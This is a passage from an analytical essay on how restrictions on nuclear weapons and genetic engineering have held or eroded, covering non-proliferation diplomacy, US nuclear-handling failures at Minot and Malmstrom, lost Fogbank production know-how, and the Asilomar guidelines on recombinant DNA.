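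These episodes support the hypothesis that regimes strengthen after shocks. But the reforms were slow, with about three decades between the treaty and the Additional Protocol, and each mainly closed the route the last offender had used. The shocks were also mild enough to learn from, since each revealed a capability and none involved the use of a weapon.

### The Khan network

The worst leak of nuclear technology began inside the industry. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers to Pakistan, where he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bombs.

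From the late 1980s, Khan and a group of middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design. A factory in Malaysia made parts, and traders in Dubai shipped them. The suppliers' controls had focused on governments and large exporters, but the network bought from small firms in many countries, and each order could look harmless. In October 2003 the United States and its allies had centrifuge parts removed from a ship bound for Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. The UN Security Council then required every state to outlaw such trade by private groups.

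Khan learned centrifuge secrets as an insider at a licensed company's contractor, and a nuclear state later put him in charge of a laboratory. His case fits the earlier arithmetic, in which one reckless holder can do more damage than ninety-nine careful ones. But his customers got less than they paid for. Libya had built only small test assemblies when it gave up its programme in December 2003. North Korea's first bomb used plutonium from its own reactor, and Iran has not built a weapon. Designs and parts did not give his customers the tacit knowledge needed to run thousands of centrifuges, and that lack gave other governments years to react.

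### Why so few states built the bomb

One explanation is that a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive and hard to hide. This chokepoint helps explain why no terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, but it does not stop a determined government. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said Pakistanis would eat grass or leaves if necessary to get the bomb, and Pakistan later built one. Scarcity also does not explain why rich countries such as Japan, which owns tonnes of separated plutonium, and Germany, which has an enrichment plant, have not built weapons.

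Security guarantees explain more of the restraint among rich countries. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear ambitions, while the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. But Britain and France built bombs while in NATO, and Sweden abandoned its programme without belonging to any alliance. Guarantees seem to reduce the demand for nuclear weapons, but they are not the only factor.

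States that cheat risk sanctions or military attack. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, with mixed results, although the prospect of sanctions may have deterred other states. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Syria has not built a weapon, but Iraq pursued one in secret for another decade. An attack can destroy a facility but leave the government still wanting a bomb and with more reason to hide its next facility.

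The fourth explanation is a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, which Robichaud thinks may matter most. It grew alongside the taboo on using them, as leaders learned what had happened to people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Regional treaties reinforced it. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967), which bans nuclear weapons from the region, and similar treaties now cover the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and much of Africa. A state that joins one signals to its neighbours that they do not need nuclear weapons either. However, near-universal membership may partly reflect a lack of interest, because a government that never wanted a weapon behaves just like one that restrains itself.

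South Africa is more informative because it had six bombs and dismantled them. It began dismantling them in 1989, as the Cold War and the fighting on its borders were ending, and joined the treaty two years later. Its security and politics therefore changed before it made a legal commitment. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil, in return for economic and security assistance.

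The four explanations work best together because they apply to different states. The scarcity of material slows poor countries and keeps out private groups. Guarantees matter most for allies that could build a bomb quickly, and the threat of punishment matters most for governments tempted to cheat. Because of the norm, other states can be more confident that abstaining is safe.

Of the four, only control over material depends mainly on the keepers' competence in Weinberg's sense. Guards have to protect stocks, accountants have to notice missing material, and licensing officials have to recognise suspicious orders. Security guarantees depend on whether allies believe them, and sanctions depend on agreement among the great powers. The norm depends on the states without nuclear weapons, which may abandon it if the nuclear states ignore their own obligations. The bomb has therefore stayed with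 a few states largely because most other governments decided they were better off without it. This is good evidence that a restriction can last, but weaker evidence that expert guardians make it last. The same arrangement would do much less to restrain a capability that most outsiders wanted to use.

### The failed conference of 2026

Members review the treaty about every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without one. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the eight-page draft to a decision because he saw there was no consensus. The main obstacle was a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats reported that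 the American delegation insisted on criticizing Iran. Iran rejected the criticism and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which had been under IAEA safeguards.

Each earlier failure also involved a regional dispute. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. The disputes in 2026 were wider. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia pushed to delete text on North Korea's weapons, and that Russia, China and Iran blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the reviews.

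The draft itself was weak because the five recognised nuclear states had removed language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, and even milder requests for transparency. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming the outcome on Iran hides these shortcomings. Sethi and Samudra (2026) trace how a passage on the sharing of nuclear weapons among allies shrank to a non-committal phrase and then disappeared. France announced nuclear cooperation with eight European partners less than two months before the conference. The cooperation could strengthen the treaty by reassuring countries that might otherwise want their own nuclear weapons, but non-aligned members may see it as expanding the role of weapons that France has promised to negotiate away.

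### Iran and the loss of inspection

The dispute over Iran concerns enriched uranium that inspectors can no longer find. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the 90 per cent used in weapons. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, estimated this could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The IAEA has not verified the stock since the bombing. It also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

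The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They also ended the inspections that had shown other governments where the uranium was. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 four Western powers were complaining that the IAEA had lost track of the stockpile for a year and a half. The only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

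On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) notes that this was the first such referral in twenty years, and that sanctions are unlikely because Russia and China hold vetoes. After the 2006 referral, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed a series of sanctions when it refused. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended those sanctions, and they returned in 2025. In 2026, by contrast, Russia and China joined Iran in stating that the referral had no legal basis.

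Iran says it remains committed to the treaty but cannot allow normal inspections while the United States threatens to bomb it again. Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, told Al Jazeera that the IAEA has no established procedure for inspecting bombed facilities, and that Iranians fear inspectors' findings would help choose the next targets. In the same report, republished by Dominican Republic Post as *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group described Iran as keeping one foot in the treaty and the other near the exit.

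Some Iranian politicians want Iran to leave the treaty. Lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV. On 23 November, Церковный (2026) reported in *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* that the lawmaker Ebrahim Azizi said deputies were willing to pass such bills. Iran's restraint had also depended partly on its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, under whom nuclear weapons were officially forbidden. American and Israeli strikes killed him in February 2026. States excluded from having nuclear weapons also change leaders, and a new leader may not choose the same restraint.

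### The disarmament promise

The nuclear powers have partly kept their side of the bargain. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 57,000 nuclear weapons, and the world total is now roughly 12,000. But New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. As Chatham House points out, the two largest arsenals are without agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. China is expanding its forces quickly, and the United States has threatened to resume testing.

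President Putin had offered to keep observing New START's central limits while the United States and Russia negotiated a successor. President Trump declined, and his secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the group's director, Daryl Kimball, reports that no negotiations with Russia or China had begun by December. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi had met in Shenzhen and discussed nuclear weapons together for the first time. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms-control talks and set no timetable. Kimball points out that the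 same three countries, with Britain and France, had issued a stronger statement on disarmament in 2022.

### Decay or deadlock

Some analysts think the treaty's bargain is breaking down. *A Broken Bargain?*, by the British research group BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's linked promises as separate, so states with nuclear weapons demand restraint from others without offering to disarm. Chatham House concludes that three failed conferences during an arms race are more than a temporary setback. If the bargain were lost, it would be hard to restore because, according to NTI, the political conditions that made the treaty possible no longer exist.

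The other reading is that diplomats are stuck but the treaty still serves its main purpose. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, observes that a single regional issue deadlocked all three conferences, and concludes that such issues should not be their focus. States remain bound by their treaty obligations when a conference fails. Only four of the eleven reviews (1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010) produced an agreed final declaration, yet the number of nuclear states grew very little over that half-century. The 1985 review succeeded even though arsenals were near their Cold War peak, relations between the superpowers were poor, and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier. The superpowers cooperated because both wanted the treaty to survive.

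The deadlock reading is much more convincing for the conferences, whose results have never closely tracked the spread of weapons, than for Iran. Twenty years ago the great powers could still enforce the rules together. Now two of them, Russia and China, protect Iran, which the IAEA's board has reported. This is erosion from within, and it comes from a change in the keepers' aims, since both still know what inspections are for. The end of New START is erosion of the same kind. So far this erosion has weakened enforcement without adding a nuclear state. If Iran readmits inspectors and accounts for its uranium, 2026 may come to be seen as another shock that the treaty survived. If Iran instead built a bomb and its neighbours then withdrew from the treaty, it would mean that the states barred from having nuclear weapons no longer trusted each other's restraint, and guarding the existing arsenals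 better would not restore that trust.

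## How the United States looked after its own nuclear weapons

The American armed forces' standards for handling nuclear weapons fell after the Cold War. The spread of the bomb to other states cannot explain this decline, because it did not weaken the American government's control over its own weapons. The American arsenal is therefore a good place to look for erosion from within.

### The flight from Minot

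On 30 August 2007 a B-52 bomber flew about 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crew thought the missiles carried no warheads. In UPI's *Lack of focus on U.S. nukes 'extreme'* (2008), Senator Carl Levin complained that nobody had missed the weapons for over 36 hours.

The fullest unclassified account is the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of advisers under Larry Welch, a former Air Force chief of staff. The Air Force was removing the warheads from cruise missiles at Minot and sending the missiles to Barksdale. They travelled six to a pylon, the frame that attaches them to the wing. Minot's maintenance squadron decided to replace one of the scheduled pylons with another whose parts would expire sooner. It recorded the change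 on the movement plan but not on the documents crews used every day, which still listed the original pylon. Nobody had prepared that pylon, and its missiles still had their warheads.

The mistake should have been harmless, because four groups had to check the missiles before take-off. The crew that opened the storage building had to establish what every missile inside was carrying before anyone did anything else, which should take about 45 minutes, but they didn't do it properly. The towing crew, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew each had to check again, and none of them followed the procedure. A convoy crew at Barksdale finally followed it and found the warheads.

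The four groups' checks weren't independent. If they had been, and each group had skipped its check one time in ten, all four would have skipped it only once in 10,000 loads. But they all believed that the missiles were unarmed, and they worked in units that had been taking shortcuts for years. Some crews no longer thought that "verify" meant they had to look, and towing crews had begun hitching up the trailer during the first check to save time. Minot had once marked unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones, but by 2007 it used a single sheet of paper. Bomber units had given up the signed form that recorded serial numbers at each handover, although the Air Force still used one for the warheads of its land-based missiles.

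Nobody above the wing, the main unit on the base, had reviewed these changes. Inspectors missed them too, partly because a nuclear inspection could involve preparing as few as one aircraft. Welch told senators that inspections had become too narrow to demonstrate readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. This decay is very close to what Kneese's remark about success and vigilance would predict, since each shortcut saved time and nothing went wrong for years.

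### How nuclear work lost its standing

Welch's panel traced the problem to the end of the Cold War. A single organisation, Strategic Air Command, ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles until June 1992. The Air Force then abolished it and divided its forces among three commands, none of which focused mainly on nuclear weapons. Elsewhere in the Pentagon, the people who worked mainly on nuclear weapons were now much more junior than before.

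| Organisation | Most senior person mainly concerned with nuclear weapons, 1990 | 2007 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Senate-confirmed assistant who reported directly to the secretary on safety and security | Deputy to an assistant with several other missions |
| Joint Staff | Two-star officer | Colonel or Navy captain |
| Air Force headquarters | Two-star general | Colonel |
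| Navy headquarters | One-star admiral | Mid-level civil servant |
| Strategic Air Command, then US Strategic Command | Four-star general | Officer one rank below colonel, in a colonel's post |

B-52 crews told the panel that they spent between 5 and 20 per cent of their time on the nuclear mission. New crews had one simulator session on it and no flights, and their instructors were not themselves qualified for nuclear work. Most of the people who handled bomber weapons had never served on nuclear alert, and had come to think of loading the weapons as an exercise. The job remained complicated even though the United States was cutting its deployed strategic warheads from over 9,000 to no more than 2,200, because it had kept most of its types of aircraft, missile and warhead, and each needed its own specialists.

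Several panels had foreseen this. In 1995 an advisory committee found the bomber crews highly competent but warned that their experience would be "short lived" unless the Air Force deliberately renewed it as people who had grown up with the nuclear mission left. In 1998 another panel reported that many people in the Navy and the Air Force no longer considered a nuclear career promising, and that the command responsible for the bombers had stopped nuclear readiness inspections for three years. In 2006 a third panel described senior leaders' attention to nuclear weapons management as "minimal at best". Welch's panel noted that defence leaders appeared to welcome each report but carried out very few of the recommendations with lasting effect.

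By 2008 the Pentagon had also discovered that the Air Force had mistakenly shipped missile components to Taiwan in 2006. The defence secretary, Robert Gates, asked James Schlesinger, a defence secretary in the 1970s, to lead a Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management. Its first report, in September 2008, found an "unambiguous, dramatic and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to the nuclear mission (Government Executive, *Panel recommends major changes to Air Force structure*, 2008). The second report covered the whole Defense Department, and Schlesinger described a "distressing degree of inattention" among its senior officers and civilians (Government Executive, *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense*, 2009).

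The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* objects that the task force moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. This worry is fair, since retired commanders may want more money and status for their old field, and a country that relies less on nuclear weapons can reasonably have its generals spend less time on them. Welch's panel conceded that there were good reasons for most of the changes it listed, but argued that the United States still had a large stockpile, which needed the same care whatever the weapons were for. The skipped checks at Minot support that argument, regardless of one's view of deterrence.

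The Navy is better evidence that decline was avoidable. It lost the same enemy in the same year, but the organisation that manages its submarine missiles had kept much the same structure and status since 1957, led by an admiral with no other job. The Schlesinger task force judged the Navy's stewardship credible. This is roughly what Weinberg hoped for from a permanent professional cadre.

### Cheating among the missile officers

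Welch's panel had also thought well of the units that ran the Air Force's land-based missiles, because they did only nuclear work. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been sharing the answers to their monthly proficiency tests.

Investigators had found the answers by chance on the phones of three officers they suspected of drug offences. At a Defense Department (2014) briefing that March, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, said that the cheating might have begun as early as November 2011. The investigation eventually implicated 100 officers, and by the time of its report it had reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so those 79 were about two-fifths of the force.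 According to figures in Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 74 of them had sent, received or asked for test material, and the other five had known about the cheating but not reported it.

None of the officers who cheated needed the answers to pass. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but commanders sometimes decided promotions on test scores alone, so officers felt they had to score 100. Wilson blamed leaders who tried to eliminate all human error through constant testing and inspection, which made crews afraid to admit weaknesses and work on them. He said the cheating had never put the weapons at risk. That may be right, but commanders could no longer tell from the scores which officers needed help.

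About three-quarters of those accused of cheating were lieutenants. Tony Carr, a retired Air Force officer, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership* that they had probably adopted the standards they found when they arrived. If so, the turnover model should also include bad habits, which new staff can learn from colleagues as easily as skills and which remain after the staff are replaced.

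The scandal also complicates the lesson of Minot, because stricter testing is the usual response to carelessness, and at Malmstrom strict testing led people to hide their mistakes. In 2008 Welch's panel had recommended keeping nuclear careers well staffed to sustain a "no defects" culture, but no one has shown that this advice led to the pressure at Malmstrom.

Nine leaders at the base lost their posts and the wing commander resigned. The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, ordered an internal review of American nuclear forces and an external one led by Welch and a retired admiral, John Harvey (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015). When Hagel presented the results that November, he disclosed that maintenance crews at the three missile bases had been sharing one set of tools for attaching warheads and sending it to one another by courier.

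### Relearning how to make Fogbank

The United States also forgot how to make Fogbank, the code name for a material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the plant in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed more Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

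According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the agency knew that making Fogbank again was one of the programme's highest risks. It had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in a small pilot plant that had survived, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the agency cut back the pilot work to pay for other warheads, and it dropped the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank. It had already learned from trouble with an earlier warhead that having made something once did not guarantee it could do so again.

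In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the idle assembly plant and its technicians ready.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that poor management did at least as much damage as lost skill. The GAO's findings support this, since it had identified the gap seven years before the batches failed. The loss was also reversible. In answers published by the Center, the NNSA says it has resolved all the production problems and that the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the work only needed some emphasis.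 The $69 million was about 2 per cent of what the NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost, but it covered relearning how to make only one material, with a pilot plant still standing and old warheads available for comparison.

The same audit describes how the NNSA, while refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, tested it under conditions that the military had specified in the 1960s and no longer used. Strategic Command took two years to point this out and another two to change the requirement, while the NNSA spent money on a new material to meet it. The Air Force officer who should have overseen the work lacked the technical expertise to do so.

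### Skills that nobody wrote down

More than a decade before the Fogbank delay, the University of Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that a country could lose the ability to design nuclear weapons. In their account, design depends on tacit knowledge, which disappears if its holders retire without training successors. The basic physics has been public for decades, but the judgement needed to turn it into a weapon is harder to pass on. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories to find out how designers acquire this judgement.

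The first plan for the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos provided for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists, their assistants and five secretaries, according to *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering. Soviet designers received a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and set out to copy it. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of Mackenzie and Spinardi's work, reports that they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on that project. These delays are an imperfect measure of missing skill, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country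 ruined by war.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapon design stopped for perhaps two human generations, anyone who wanted the bomb would have to reinvent it. They qualified this conclusion because everyone would still know that a bomb was possible, civilian nuclear power and other industries would preserve related skills, and nobody could rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon.

Their argument applies to keepers as well as outsiders. Outsiders who lack tacit knowledge need more time to build a weapon, as the customers of the Khan network did, but keepers need the same kind of knowledge to judge whether their ageing weapons remain safe and reliable. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast. Computer models could not replace their judgement. During a pause in testing that began in 1958, designers came to trust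 their calculations more, and one recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so nearly everyone who designed one and saw it tested must now be close to retirement or past it.

A loss of skill could make an existing arsenal more dangerous to keep long before it stopped a determined government from building a bomb. That government may be satisfied with one crude device that probably works, whereas the arsenal's keepers have to vouch for thousands of complicated weapons for decades.

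### Whether the repairs held

The Air Force's civilian and military heads resigned in June 2008. The Schlesinger task force proposed putting all of the service's nuclear bombers and missiles under one command (Garamone 2008, *Task Force Recommends New Air Force Nuclear Command*). That October the Air Force announced Global Strike Command, according to The Black Vault, largely reversing its 1992 decision. It also issued new handling instructions. Welch's panel had asked for signed handovers, separate storage for armed and unarmed missiles, and inspections that tested everything a unit would have to do in a crisis. The task force's executive director told Air & Space Forces Magazine that its members thought the Air Force "immensely responsive" to their first 33 recommendations.

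Within about three years of that announcement, officers under the new command were probably cheating. The first round of reform had dealt with the failures that led to Minot, but the next failure occurred in a part of the force that the reformers had considered healthy. The second round changed the incentives. Wilson promised to give more weight to performance in the field and less to perfect classroom scores, and to give crew commanders more responsibility. His staff interviewed 835 people and drew up nearly 400 proposals. In its 2015 budget, the Air Force requested $455 million for the missile squadrons and their support.

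Official evidence about this second round is thinner. Congress's auditors reported in 2017 that the Pentagon had made progress on the 2014 recommendations but should monitor that progress and its risks better. By then the Air Force had disciplined 14 airmen in another drug case, this time among troops guarding missiles at a Wyoming base. Launch officers are typically between 22 and 27, so hardly any who took the tests in 2013 can still be on missile crews, and the reforms now depend on people who have only heard about the scandal.

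The laboratories have had more success, at least by their own account. After testing ended, the government gave them some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and let them continue underground experiments with plutonium that stop short of a nuclear explosion. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, these facilities have helped recruit and train a new generation of weapons scientists. They also mean that trainees don't have to learn only from their colleagues' memories. Written records have also helped. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses the production records of Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made the plutonium cores of warheads and, unlike the makers of Fogbank, documented every process in detail. But in the institute's paper, senior managers at the laboratories say that confidence in the stockpile ultimately rests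 on expert judgement, and without a full test nobody can be sure how good that judgement is.

One could read the whole history as evidence of resilience. A crew at Barksdale followed the rules and found the warheads, and no one was hurt. Investigators then published embarrassing findings, senior people lost their jobs, and the Air Force rebuilt what it had dismantled. Few other nuclear states publish such inquiries, so the American record may look worse than theirs only because more of it is public.

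This has some merit and fits the hypothesis that regimes strengthen after shocks. But the warnings of 1995, 1998 and 2006 had described the decline accurately and changed little. Reform came only after an incident that embarrassed the government. The inspections meant to catch such problems had found neither the missing warheads nor the cheating, and luck played a large part in both discoveries. The warheads were missing for a day and a half before anyone noticed, and the cheating might have continued if three of the officers had not come under suspicion for drugs.

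## Genetic engineering and research on dangerous pathogens

Unlike the Air Force, which waited for an accident, molecular biologists in 1974 stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was hurt. The meeting they held the next year at Asilomar, in California, is the best-known case of experts restraining themselves.

### The moratorium and the guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result, which they called recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether a harmless bacterium could become dangerous in the process. Many of the researchers were biochemists, who had less experience than microbiologists in managing biological risks, as *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* points out. At a conference in 1973, participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford,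 organised the academy's panel.

In July 1974 the panel published a letter asking scientists to postpone experiments that added resistance genes to bacteria that lacked them, or that linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* notes that Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose method had made such work practical, also signed. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, for an advisory committee. NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October.

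About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most experiments could go ahead with containment that matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned these principles into detailed rules, which the National Institutes of Health issued in June 1976. Any biologist with suitable facilities and approval could do the work, so this was a mild form of gatekeeping, closer to licensing than to nuclear secrecy.

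The guidelines were not law, and at first they bound only researchers with NIH money, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies chose to comply. Members of Congress proposed licensing laboratories and a total moratorium, but no bill reached the floor of either house. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, feared inflexible laws and preferred guidelines that scientists would follow out of professional obligation and fear of losing their grants. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how the molecular biologists' own organisation in Europe let each country choose between the American rules and a British set.

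### Why the rules loosened

The 1976 guidelines for recombinant DNA research contained no procedure for changing them, and NIH did not issue a revision until December 1978. The rules then loosened quickly.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| December 1978 | NIH revised rules it now considered needlessly strict, and added a public procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | NIH lowered containment for many experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that about 80 per cent of studies used. Many researchers now had to notify only a local safety committee |
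| November 1980 | NIH lowered containment for other host organisms and changed the notification rules again |
| July 1981 | NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | NIH revised the rules again but kept them mandatory for institutions it funded |

Much of this change followed evidence about the risks. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that such experiments were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. Government scientists then tested a deliberately pessimistic case in mice and found that viral DNA carried by the bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH first relaxed the rules for the strain that scientists had studied most, as one would expect if it was responding to evidence.

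Demand was also growing. Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, and in June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent living things made by genetic engineering. The 1981 exemption was a response to a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, which had to process the applications. That April the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. Baltimore had sat on the panel that called for the moratorium in 1974. A working group disagreed with the proposal, and in February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory.

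The historian Susan Wright has argued that commercial competition and the threat of legislation explain more of the relaxation than the evidence does. She points out that studies of K-12 reveal little about other organisms. Her objection is strongest against the changes of November 1980, which went beyond the main strain tested. It is much weaker against the exemption for K-12, which laboratories worldwide have used for half a century without a known outbreak. Other industrial countries loosened their rules at about the same time, but they were reading the same studies and competing for the same industry, so their decisions don't show whether evidence or commercial pressure mattered more.

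The episode probably delayed research by two or three years at most. Within six years of the regime's start, its keepers had loosened the rules because they learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. This counts as decay only if the strictness of the rules is the sole measure. A majority of the keepers also declined to abolish the rules when some colleagues wanted to.

### The committee's second career

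By 1982 the RAC's work was "in some ways winding down", according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*. A presidential commission suggested in a report that the committee take on a new task, reviewing experiments that put DNA into patients, and it did. One reason to want such review was that an American researcher had carried out the first of these experiments in Italy and Israel in 1980. He was later censured for misleading regulators and lost his access to NIH funding, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014).

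In 1990, each proposed trial needed approval from a subcommittee, the full RAC and the NIH director. NIH then merged the two committees and allowed faster written reviews of treatments for single patients (Federal Register, 1996). In 1996 the director proposed abolishing the RAC because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already had legal authority over such trials. The committee survived, but in 1997 it lost the power to approve or reject trials.

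Two years later an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then found that researchers running trials with similar viruses had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events to it. Even so, the committee's role continued to shrink. From 2016 it reviewed only exceptional proposals, and in 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual experiments, renamed it and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies. Much of this change moved duties to the FDA, which had stronger powers, so it is weak evidence that oversight decayed. The failure to report events promptly is stronger evidence, because researchers ignored a duty while the committee still existed to receive the reports.

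The guidelines have lasted for fifty years and are still organised around the technique that alarmed people in 1974. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026). A comparison by NIH (2026) shows that the existing guidelines apply to research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA, whereas the new scope would include natural germs that cause human disease. The existing rules can therefore apply to a harmless modified bacterium while leaving a lethal unmodified one to other regulations.

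### What Asilomar left out

*A Controversy On Tape* lists questions the technique raised at the time: whether modified organisms could threaten public health, whether it was ethical to move genes between species, and whether people would eventually engineer other people. The organisers of Asilomar confined the meeting to the public health question, and also left out biological weapons. Wright and another historian, Sheldon Krimsky, have criticised this choice, which turned a political dispute into a technical one about laboratory safety. Their criticism resembles Dahl's complaint about nuclear experts, because the people who chose the question were also best placed to answer it.

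Laypeople did get a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where in 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend some of this research and appointed a panel of residents who were not specialists. After months of hearings, the panel recommended that the work proceed with some safeguards beyond those NIH required. Its members evidently could reach a competent judgement once they had the information, as Dahl would have predicted.

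The omission of weapons looks worse in hindsight. Johnson reports that in June 1982 the RAC decided against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibited such work. The Soviet Union had joined the convention but was secretly violating it with a large weapons programme that used genetic engineering. A clause in an American funding rule would not have stopped Soviet scientists. But the restraint agreed at Asilomar dealt with accidents among people who wanted to avoid them, so we cannot infer from its record how well scientists can restrain a government that wants to cause harm.

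In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) mark fifty years since the Asilomar conference and the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. They contrast a meeting that individual scientists organised with a treaty between states. Scientists and others returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for an anniversary conference. This time the agenda included biological weapons and the risks of combining biotechnology with AI.

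### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

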